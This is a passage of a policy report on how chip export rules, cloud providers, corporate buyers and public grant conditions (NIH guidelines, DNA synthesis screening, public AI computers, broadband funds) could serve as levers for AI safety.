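Singapore's government responded that it did not condone companies using their links with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could end South-East Asia's data centre boom, which gives the region's governments a strong reason to cooperate.

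Malaysia had already begun requiring permits for the export and transit of high-performance US chips in July 2025, days after news outlets reported that the US was considering restrictions on the country. Shortly before the November rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The timing suggests that Malaysia was trying to keep its access to chips, though the interest in power use suggests it had domestic concerns as well.

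### Could chip exports carry safety conditions?

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the US and its allies regulate the most capable AI models for safety at home, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undermining the arrangement. A country that wanted plenty of chips would then have a reason to adopt similar safety rules.

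The Diffusion Rule shows how officials could write such a condition. BIS could offer larger allocations to data centres that rent their biggest clusters only to developers who let an outside body test their models, or to countries whose laws require such tests. The threshold would have to be far higher than 12 million TPP, or the condition would mostly burden companies that could never train a dangerous model.

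Verification is the main technical problem. A chip performs the same kinds of arithmetic whether it is training a model to design medicines or to write malicious software. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a partial solution in which chips occasionally record the weights of the model in training, and inspectors compare these records with the developer's account of the training run. This could show that a developer had hidden a large run or broken a rule on how to conduct it. It would not show that the finished model was safe, because there is no generally accepted test for that. The scheme also requires hardware that resists tampering by an owner with years of physical access, and it would not cover chips that lack the feature.

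A condition on chip sales also applies to the wrong companies. The data centre operator owns the chips but may know little about its tenant's model, and the chip maker knows even less. They can pass on a question about ownership fairly easily, because the answer is just a name and address. To pass on a requirement for safety tests, they would need someone able to judge the results, such as CAISI or a similar body abroad, and the tenant's permission to examine the model, which is its most valuable property.

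The more modest Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export. That would help against smuggling, and inspectors would need to know where chips are before they could enforce anything more ambitious. But even limited features like this have met opposition. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Within days, Nvidia publicly rejected building "kill switches" or backdoors into its products, arguing that hackers would exploit them. A location check would not let anyone disable a chip, but foreign buyers may not believe that.

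The US would also find it awkward to require tests from foreign developers that it leaves voluntary at home. Foreign governments could reasonably see this as protection for American companies. The current administration wants other countries to adopt American technology, and BIS (2026) repeated that commitment when it announced the November rule. The Diffusion Rule required mainly security measures and still provoked enough protest to end it. A demand for model testing would probably face more resistance, unless a serious accident changed opinion first.

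### Chinese chips, smuggling and changing rules

A buyer's alternative to US chips is to use Chinese ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most of them in China, leaving few for foreign data centres. Buyers also face pressure not to use Huawei's chips. In May 2025, a week after BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export rules, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system built on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the statement a day later. BIS was thus making the alternative less attractive as well as restricting exports of US chips.

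The November rule also limits this option by making it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers. According to Holland & Knight, this part of the rule also affects Israeli designers, who can't qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Such restrictions can protect the gatekeeper's leverage for some years, but they also increase demand for chips and factories it doesn't control.

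Smugglers evade all of these conditions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe. Court cases provide firmer but smaller numbers. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company building a large data centre in Malaysia, of diverting Nvidia chips.

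Closing the rental market could make smuggling worse. National Law Review notes that a Chinese company had little reason to risk diverting chips while it could apparently rent the same computing power legally. If the November rule works as BIS intends, some of those customers will do without, some will buy Chinese chips, and others will pay more to smugglers. The rule would then spread customer checks among law-abiding data centres but also push part of the trade to places without such checks.

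The rules have also changed often enough to weaken the offer of access to chips in return for meeting conditions. BIS made or revised major controls on AI chips in October 2022, October 2023, April, October and December 2024, and January 2025, then abandoned the January 2025 rule that May. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on selling certain chips directly to China, with customer checks among the conditions. Ten months later, BIS tightened the rules on renting chips.

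The Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement, for a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China, to a different part of the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, more than a year after the question arose.

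In November BIS said that this requirement had always covered data centres where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing power, and it told companies in breach to report themselves. But WilmerHale points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to export rules. Morrison Foerster considers the new reading open to dispute. An operator that followed the earlier advice now has good reason to doubt that following the current rule will protect it if the rule changes again.

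BIS may also lack the authority to impose all of the November rule. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government. Data centre operators must therefore weigh the cost of thorough customer checks against the chance that a court, a new Congress or BIS will change the terms. BIS is taking comments until mid-January 2027, about a month before data centres that already serve restricted companies need their licences.

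## Cloud providers and corporate buyers as private gatekeepers

The chip rule of November 2026 makes data centre operators question their tenants on the US government's behalf. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could also set their own conditions and ask about a model's safety as well as its owner's nationality. Large companies that buy AI products could do the same with their suppliers. Existing private conditions mostly cover permitted uses, data protection and management procedures. There is no public evidence that any major cloud company makes developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before renting them the chips to train it.

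### Why a few companies could set terms for many

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place. A data centre that size costs so much to build that many developers rent instead, often from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google. Each of these companies serves many developers, so a condition set by one could reach a good part of the industry. Governments already make banks check their customers for money laundering, and far fewer companies can host frontier training than can run a bank.

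Anthropic's accounts show how heavily a developer can depend on such suppliers. The company spent $5.6 billion on computing capacity in the second quarter of 2026, equal to nearly half its revenue, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). It warned investors that it would face a significant risk if it could not secure enough capacity.

### Four roles for a cloud provider

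In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) make the fullest proposal for using this position. They argue that providers should have legal duties as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, and describe four roles for them.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Adequate against opportunistic attackers if the customer also takes care, but not against well-resourced experts |
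| Record keeper | Record who uses how much computing power | Already routine |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and whether their computing matches what they reported | Likely for identity, type of work and amount of computing; impossible for finer details without seeing code or data |
| Enforcer | Limit or cut off a customer's access | Easy for a whole account, but not yet for a single model |

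Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size. A developer tells its cloud provider that it will train several small models, which the law does not cover, but the provider then sees all the chips working together on one job for three months. The provider asks for an explanation, as a bank might ask about an unusual transfer. If the answer is unconvincing, the provider can report the developer to the regulator or restrict its access until the regulator has investigated.

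In this example the provider enforces a rule that a government has made. Heim and colleagues also suggest that providers could add safety requirements to their own terms of service, which would need no new law. The provider would then be a gatekeeper in its own right and would have to decide for itself what counts as safe.

### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

Providers charge for each hour a customer uses a chip, so they can estimate how much computing the customer has done. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Each chip can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the run cannot exceed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips rarely work at full speed, and at 40 percent of that speed the total would be about 0.7 × 10²⁶.

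President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To tell whether this developer had crossed it, the provider would need data on how heavily the chips were used, in addition to the bill. If the developer had rented the same chips for only 20 days, the maximum would be about 0.34 × 10²⁶ operations, and the provider could tell from the bill alone that the developer had not crossed the threshold.

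The provider can also learn something about the type of work. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy on one job for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while running a finished model for users involves many short tasks and demand that varies over the day. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell the two apart at large scale, though a developer might disguise its work or split it between providers so that none sees the whole run. They therefore want providers to submit reports in a standard form so that a regulator can combine them.

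None of this information shows whether a model is safe. Without access to the developer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what the model was trained on or whether anyone ran a particular safety test. Two training runs can produce identical bills even if only one of the resulting models refuses to help with a biological weapon. Confidential computing hides data from the hardware's owner while proving which program ran on it. It may eventually let a developer show that it ran a test without revealing the model, but somebody would still have to judge the result.

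### Customer checks above a threshold

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a simpler scheme, borrowed from banking, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. A provider would verify the identity of any customer whose computing passed a threshold, keep records, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile written by the government. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and adjust the threshold as training became more efficient. The US would also try to persuade other countries to adopt similar checks, because customers could otherwise switch to providers abroad.

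Egan and Heim preferred having cloud providers check the identities of large customers to relying on chip export controls alone. A cloud provider can cut off rented computing power at any time, but an exporter can't recall a chip after selling it. A threshold would exempt small customers from the checks. Knowing who is training the largest models would let a government ask those developers about safety, though Egan and Heim did not claim that identity checks would make a model safer.

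In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those who trained large models with capabilities useful for hacking. The rule rested on the 2023 executive order on AI and a 2021 order on malicious hacking, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition of reportable models could cover every sufficiently large model, because the department had not yet set the technical limits.

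The Department of Commerce proposal was still a draft in March 2025, and there is no sign that it has been finalised since. President Trump had revoked the AI order that January but left in place the 2021 order, which he had issued himself. The November 2026 chip rule covers data centres abroad, so it does not replace the proposal inside the United States.

American providers still have to consider export law. According to Kharon, a risk-data company, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that cloud services used to train models for Chinese-headquartered developers may need a licence if the provider knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A provider that doesn't ask customers about such links is less likely to know of them, a problem that customer checks were meant to solve.

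### What cloud companies' use policies require

Cloud companies already set conditions through the use policies their customers accept. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google each had general rules for all its computing services that prohibited activities such as crime, hacking and spam. A developer renting chips to train its own model had to follow these rules, but they did not require it to test the model or publish a safety framework.

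Customers who used a ready-made model through one of the companies' AI services faced stricter rules:

- Amazon prohibited disinformation, the abuse of children, and weapons that kill without human authorisation or control. The last of these is close to one of the two prohibitions that Anthropic refused to drop for the Pentagon. Customers who used AI for consequential decisions also had to assess the risks and provide suitable human oversight.
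- Microsoft's code of conduct gave customers more to do. They had to provide human oversight and put technical limits on what users could enter and what the system could produce. It also banned tracking people without their consent.
- Google prohibited malware, fraud and attempts to get round safety filters. It allowed automated decisions in high-stakes areas such as healthcare if a person supervised them.

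All three companies also sell access to other developers' models, under conditions set mostly by the developer. A customer who uses Claude through Amazon, for example, has to accept Anthropic's usage policy. This can spread a developer's standard to thousands of businesses that have never dealt with the developer directly, but it puts no pressure on the developer.

A 2025 case shows that a provider can enforce such rules but may depend on outsiders to discover a breach. In August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft bans the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data, and he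 credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The newspaper also reported that the unit had quickly moved the recordings and, according to its sources, planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft could not stop the surveillance if another supplier was willing to take the customer.

### Microsoft's suppliers and ISO/IEC 42001

Large companies can also set conditions for the AI products they buy. The best-documented case is Microsoft's use of ISO/IEC 42001, which UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* describes as the first international management system standard for AI. The standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks and documents its systems. A certificate shows that an auditor has examined these procedures, but not that a particular model is safe.

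Microsoft used to require some suppliers to hold this certificate, but no longer does. Lippert, of the audit firm Schellman, wrote that the supplier rules introduced in September 2024 would make certification mandatory for sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft kept the requirement in its 2025 guide, which gave credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis as examples of sensitive uses. Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), published in March, every AI supplier can choose between the certificate and an independent assessment against Microsoft's own AI requirements.

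| | 2025 rules | Rules since March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI suppliers that need independent assurance | Those that publish AI systems | Those that publish, install or run them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mandatory for sensitive uses, optional for others | Optional for all |
| Assessor for Microsoft's AI requirements | From Microsoft's preferred list | Anyone with suitable qualifications |
| Red teaming before deployment | Required | Requirement removed |
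| Prohibited AI practices | No separate requirement | Suppliers must not engage in them |

Microsoft extended its condition to more suppliers while making it easier to meet. The change to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, matters most for safety because it removed a requirement to test the system itself. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports this change as part of a general consolidation that cut the number of requirements from 67 to 63. Schellman sells these assessments, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much Microsoft relaxed the rules.

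Suppliers in Microsoft's SSPA programme must declare every year that they meet its requirements. If a supplier misses the 90-day deadline, its status changes from green to red, and Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new orders that fall under the programme. New suppliers can't start work until they have complied, according to Microsoft's *SSPA* page. Blocking orders is a more certain penalty than most government buyers can impose, but the supplier chooses and pays the assessor, who may therefore be reluctant to find fault.

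There is little evidence that the condition increased certification. The 2024 ISO Survey, the usual count of management-system certificates, covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001 (Global STD, 2025). Two early adopters also seem to have had other reasons for getting certified. AWS announced its certification in November 2024, two months after Microsoft's rule began, but it competes with Microsoft and presented the certificate as assurance for its own customers. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025, about eight months before Microsoft began offering Claude in its Copilot assistant. It may have expected large customers to ask for certification, but nothing links its decision to Microsoft in particular.

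Microsoft's change of policy makes a better test possible. In March 2026, Microsoft stopped requiring ISO certificates from suppliers with sensitive uses, a requirement it had never applied to other AI suppliers. If suppliers with sensitive uses now give up their certificates more often than the others do, Microsoft's requirement was probably the reason they held them. ISO certificates normally last three years, so the first ones obtained under the 2024 rule will not expire until late 2027.

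The ISO certificate could keep spreading even if it is optional, because a supplier can show it to any customer, while an assessment against Microsoft's requirements is useful mainly to Microsoft. A supplier with several large customers may well find the certificate cheaper than a separate assessment for each.

### Can a supplier take its chips back over safety?

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX, which also develops the Grok models. Elon Musk wrote on X that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff, was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity, and after that was willing to lease them a data centre. Musk also promised to provide computing power to other AI companies that take "the right steps", according to Willison, a software developer who quotes the posts.

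Musk added that SpaceX "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Fortune (2026) noted that the companies' announcement did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX's description of the contract in its securities filing, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions only that either side may end it with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could end the contract over a safety concern, but the filing does not commit Anthropic to any safety standard.

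The right to cancel would also be slow to use in an emergency. Neither side can cancel before the initial terms end in January and March 2027. Infobae calculates that if SpaceX gave notice on those dates, Anthropic would keep the chips until about the end of April and the end of June, respectively. A developer could finish a large training run in that time.

SpaceX also has commercial reasons to use the right. Later in May, Musk wrote that SpaceX might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight", as The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports. If SpaceX reclaimed the chips, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had acted for safety or to favour Grok. But SpaceX also has a strong reason to leave them with Anthropic, which accounted for about 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in IBTimes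 UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*.

### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic's prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its investors, competitors, customers and suppliers. If one of these companies stopped a developer from training its next model, it would lose money as an investor and lose a large customer as a supplier, but it might gain as a competitor. These companies therefore have reasons both to overlook a real danger and to exaggerate a small one.

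Their contracts also limit what they can do after signing. According to Infobae, most of Anthropic's agreements with the three companies can be cancelled only for a serious breach that the offending side fails to correct, and Anthropic must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. The full terms are not public, so Amazon may have made this capacity conditional on safety tests, but it can hardly add such a condition now without Anthropic's consent.

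Large developers are also finding other sources of computing capacity. Anthropic has started leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that partners run for it. In July 2026 it announced a deal with the chip maker AMD for up to two gigawatts of capacity, and it has leased another 401 megawatts from TeraWulf, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. By comparison, SpaceX's first data centre for Anthropic provides a little over 300 megawatts. Each new supplier makes a threat from any of the others less serious, although a developer with its own data centres still depends on a few chip makers.

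A smaller developer can't build data centres, but it can move to another cloud if its provider asks for tests that other providers don't. Providers probably have the most leverage over a mid-sized developer that needs a very large cluster for several months and has no long-term contract. Such a developer may be less likely than the market leaders to train the most dangerous models. Google and Microsoft train their own models in their own data centres, so no outside cloud provider can impose conditions on them. Heim and colleagues would close this gap by applying the same duties to a provider's internal use.

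Investors can also impose conditions. Microsoft's investment in G42, for example, came with a security agreement, though that agreement did not concern the safety of models.

### Objections from competition law and privacy

A provider that acts alone risks losing customers to its rivals. If the three largest providers agreed on the same safety condition, developers would have far fewer alternatives, but an agreement between competitors to refuse customers is the kind of conduct competition law exists to prevent. Providers also need to compare records to catch a developer that splits a training run between them. Even sharing that information could raise antitrust problems, so Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what antitrust law allows.

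Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only providers with very large AI data centres and customers whose projects cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a good answer to the worry about burdening small firms, but it is less reassuring to a developer that competes with its own cloud provider, because the scheme would cover both. Such developers would be better protected if a government, rather than their competitor, set the access condition, applied it to the providers' own models and let developers appeal against a refusal.

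The privacy objection is that a developer's code, training data and model weights are among its most valuable secrets. This objection is fairly weak against customer checks, because providers already hold names, bills and usage records, and a high threshold would exclude almost all individuals. European data protection law also restricts the use of information about people much more than information about companies. The objection holds for safety tests, because a provider can't currently verify them without seeing the code or data that the developer wants to protect.

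Foreign customers also have reason to worry that an American provider might pass its records to the US government. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight risks government overreach and could make it harder for US providers to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. They propose common international standards that protect privacy. Without such standards, some foreign customers may choose a local cloud company, where American providers' conditions would not apply.

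## Conditions on public grants: DNA screening, national AI computers and state broadband money

Scientists who dislike the terms of a government grant can seldom find another funder as large, whereas a cloud company that adds safety terms may lose customers to a rival. US research agencies have used this leverage since 1976. Their conditions on genetic engineering and on purchases of synthetic DNA aim to prevent severe accidents and deliberate misuse. The terms for using public AI computers mostly concern who may use them and for what. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a condition on broadband money that would instead reward US states for having fewer rules on AI.

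### The NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, producing "recombinant DNA". Some feared that a modified microbe could escape from a laboratory and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, published guidelines in June 1976. They ranked experiments by risk, required stronger containment for the riskier ones and prohibited a few.

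The guidelines are a condition of NIH funding, not a law. Under the current text, an institution that receives any NIH support for research with recombinant or synthetic DNA must follow them in all such research that it conducts or sponsors, including projects that NIH does not fund.

If NIH funds recombinant DNA research in one university laboratory, every other laboratory there doing such research must follow the same rules, even if its money comes from companies or charities. If any of them breaks the rules, NIH can suspend or end its funding for recombinant DNA research anywhere in the university, so the university has its own reason to monitor them all. It does so through a biosafety committee, which must include at least two outsiders. Because the university can't apply looser rules to projects without NIH money, the rules spread within the institution whether or not a single system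 is cheaper.

Companies with no NIH money were free to ignore the guidelines. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended them to industry, but passed none. Firms in the field generally said they would comply anyway. Eli Lilly, which wanted to make human insulin in modified bacteria, asked NIH to let it exceed the guidelines' ten-litre limit on the volume of bacteria grown, although no grant required it to ask. In 1980 NIH set up a procedure that let companies submit projects for review without giving away trade secrets.

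Several pressures probably led firms to follow the guidelines. The bills gave them a reason to show that the country didn't need a law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city in 1977, and some other towns passed similar rules, so firms in those places had to comply. A firm that paid for research at an NIH-funded university had to accept the guidelines for that work. Early biotechnology firms also hired many of their scientists from universities, where the guidelines were already routine.

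Compliance also became easier as NIH relaxed the guidelines several times from 1978 onwards, because experience suggested that most of the experiments were less dangerous than people had feared. NIH did not inspect companies, so the evidence that they complied is mostly their own statements and the projects they submitted. The grant condition may have helped industry mainly by producing a finished text that city councils and companies could adopt instead of writing their own.

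### How much of the DNA market screened before it had to

Biologists now order much of their DNA from firms that synthesise it. Suppliers that screen orders check whether the requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. Hopkins (2026) reports in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that suppliers began screening in the late 2000s because they worried about biosecurity, their reputations and possible regulation. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A group of leading suppliers, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agreed on a common screening procedure.

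Before any funding condition applied, the consortium's members held an estimated 80 percent of the world market, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), so about one order in five probably went unscreened. In February 2026, ten months after the first US condition was due to take effect, *Competitive Compliance*, by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), still gave the experts' estimate of the unscreened share as 20 percent. Both figures are rough, and the second may simply repeat the first, but they give no sign that the condition increased the share of orders screened.

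Voluntary adoption also looks more complete than it is when measured by market share, because a few large suppliers can account for most sales. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Progress, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA. It proposes that more than 80 percent of companies screen by 2030 and argues that only legal mandates will achieve this. In its model of a determined attacker, patchy screening gives almost no protection, and the benefit rises quickly only after coverage passes 50 to 60 percent.

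The remaining suppliers have a commercial reason not to screen, because screening costs money and delays orders while most of the benefit goes to the public. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack calls the existing arrangement "largely an honor system" and warns that a supplier that skips screening may win the order. Gammack's company sells synthetic DNA and screens its orders, so it would gain from a rule that required its competitors to do the same.

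### The 2024 framework

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI described the combination of AI and biotechnology as a pressing security risk. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, the order directed funding agencies to require grant recipients to use suppliers that followed a screening framework. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the framework in April 2024. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science funding were to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, only from these suppliers.

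The framework did not oblige suppliers to comply, but *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that a supplier that refused would lose a significant part of the US market. That part is probably very large, since *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of US customers. Agencies passed the requirement on in their paperwork. The Department of Energy, for example, instructed its grant officers through *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) and wrote a new clause for its research contracts.

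The condition was easy to meet. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025), a supplier declared that it followed the framework, and a researcher could comply by finding that declaration on the supplier's website. This is very close to the condition in the earlier sketch that nobody checks.

A few suppliers left evidence of why they complied. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* mentions the grant condition and declares that the company complies. The condition evidently prompted the declaration, but the company may have screened its orders all along. A supplier in Germany is a better example of changed conduct. It told IFP that it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. This is one unnamed company, but it is a clear case of conditional adoption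 outside the country that set the condition. Hopkins expects US market-access requirements to spread screening abroad in this way, without a treaty.

Tests have found gaps in screening, including at some suppliers that said they screened.

### From declarations to certified suppliers

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the purchasing rule was due to begin, Trump ordered OSTP to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The order also aimed to extend screening to research that receives no federal money. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, this includes an estimated quarter of US research on human pathogens.

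OSTP missed the deadline by 15 months. A stricter second stage of the old framework was still due on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. Suppliers could therefore hardly know which standard to invest in.

On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a national policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how it works. Funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use a screening tool that the standards agency NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers instead of relying on their declarations. A researcher who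 breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The new policy makes false compliance easier to detect and its consequences more serious. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays several experts' reactions reported in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verification real progress, but said that NIST had a lot to do in a short time and might not get the money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that the policy covers only federally funded researchers and hoped that it would push suppliers to screen every customer.

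The policy encourages suppliers to screen privately funded orders too but does not require it, so whether they do depends largely on cost. A supplier that has installed a verified tool can probably run private orders through it cheaply. Checking customers takes more work. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders only once, the manual check adds about 7 to 20 percent and the AI-assisted check less than 2 percent. At the lower cost, many suppliers would probably rather check everyone than ask each customer who is paying for the research. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to bear the cost.

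A later president could also withdraw the policy. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), ARI asked Congress to write the funding condition into law and support screening beyond federally funded research. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen (The Decoder, *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). Bills in both houses of Congress would cover the whole US market, and major US suppliers have endorsed such legislation.

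### Terms for using public AI computers

Governments also give researchers time on publicly funded AI computers, and could ask for safety tests in return. In 2019 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly recommended adding safety and robustness criteria to public funding for AI research, according to MeriTalk. The main programmes have not adopted such conditions.

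| Programme | Who can apply | Main terms | Model safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot since January 2024 | US-based researchers and teachers, and some small firms | Review of the proposal; the rules of whichever agency or company supplies the computer | No known requirement |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK-based researchers and companies | Review of the proposal; research security checks; acceptable-use rules | No known requirement |
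| EU AI Factories | Researchers and companies in the EU and other participating countries, with priority for start-ups and small firms | Review of the proposal, including its ethics; a report on the results | No known requirement |
| California's CalCompute | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

These terms mostly control eligibility and permitted uses. NAIRR came closest to a safety condition in its first call for proposals, which favoured research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The call gave computing power to people who already wanted to study safety, but it did not require anyone else to test a model.

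CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, does not exist yet. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, set up a group to plan the cluster and report by 1 January 2027, and the state must still find the money to build it. Under the law, the cluster should support safe and ethical AI. The planners could turn this into a testing requirement, but they don't have to.

A testing requirement on public computers would miss the models most likely to cause a severe accident, because frontier developers train those on far larger systems. Isambard-AI in Bristol, part of the UK resource, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and draws about 5 megawatts. JUPITER in Germany, which supports one of the EU's AI Factories, has about 24,000 of these chips and draws under 20 megawatts. The first data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceX provides about 60 times as much power as Isambard-AI uses.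 Power is only a rough measure of computing capacity, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion.

A single project using all of Isambard-AI at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 18 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's AI order. In practice, many projects share the machine, and NAIRR likewise divides the computing time that agencies and companies lend it among hundreds of projects.

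A frontier developer therefore has little to gain from applying. University groups and start-ups have fewer alternatives, and could pick up habits such as testing a model before publishing its weights if access depended on it. The programmes could enforce such a condition fairly easily, since most allocations run out within months and users often want another. But it would burden many people whose models pose little danger. The programmes probably do more for safety by letting independent researchers use public computers to study models than they would by setting conditions for everyone else.

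### Broadband money and state AI laws

In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which gives states $42.45 billion to extend fast internet connections. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, rewrote the rules in June 2025. Its *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025) said the change would remove red tape and save money. States had to collect new bids under rules that favoured cheaper technologies, and nearly half of the budget was not needed for construction. States had planned to spend leftover money on other uses, including helping people get online, but NTIA withdrew its approval for them.

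On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that linked this remaining money to AI policy. The order directed officials to identify state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or force developers to make unconstitutional disclosures, according to the text quoted by Telecompetitor. It also gave NTIA 90 days to issue a notice making states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as quoted in POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*.

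NTIA missed the deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reports that the agency wanted more time to review comments and consult state officials. NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said the restriction would target only "a handful of states", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). On 30 June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, written before late October, says NTIA had approved every state's construction plan but had not settled how states could spend the remaining money. No state is known to have lost money over an AI law.

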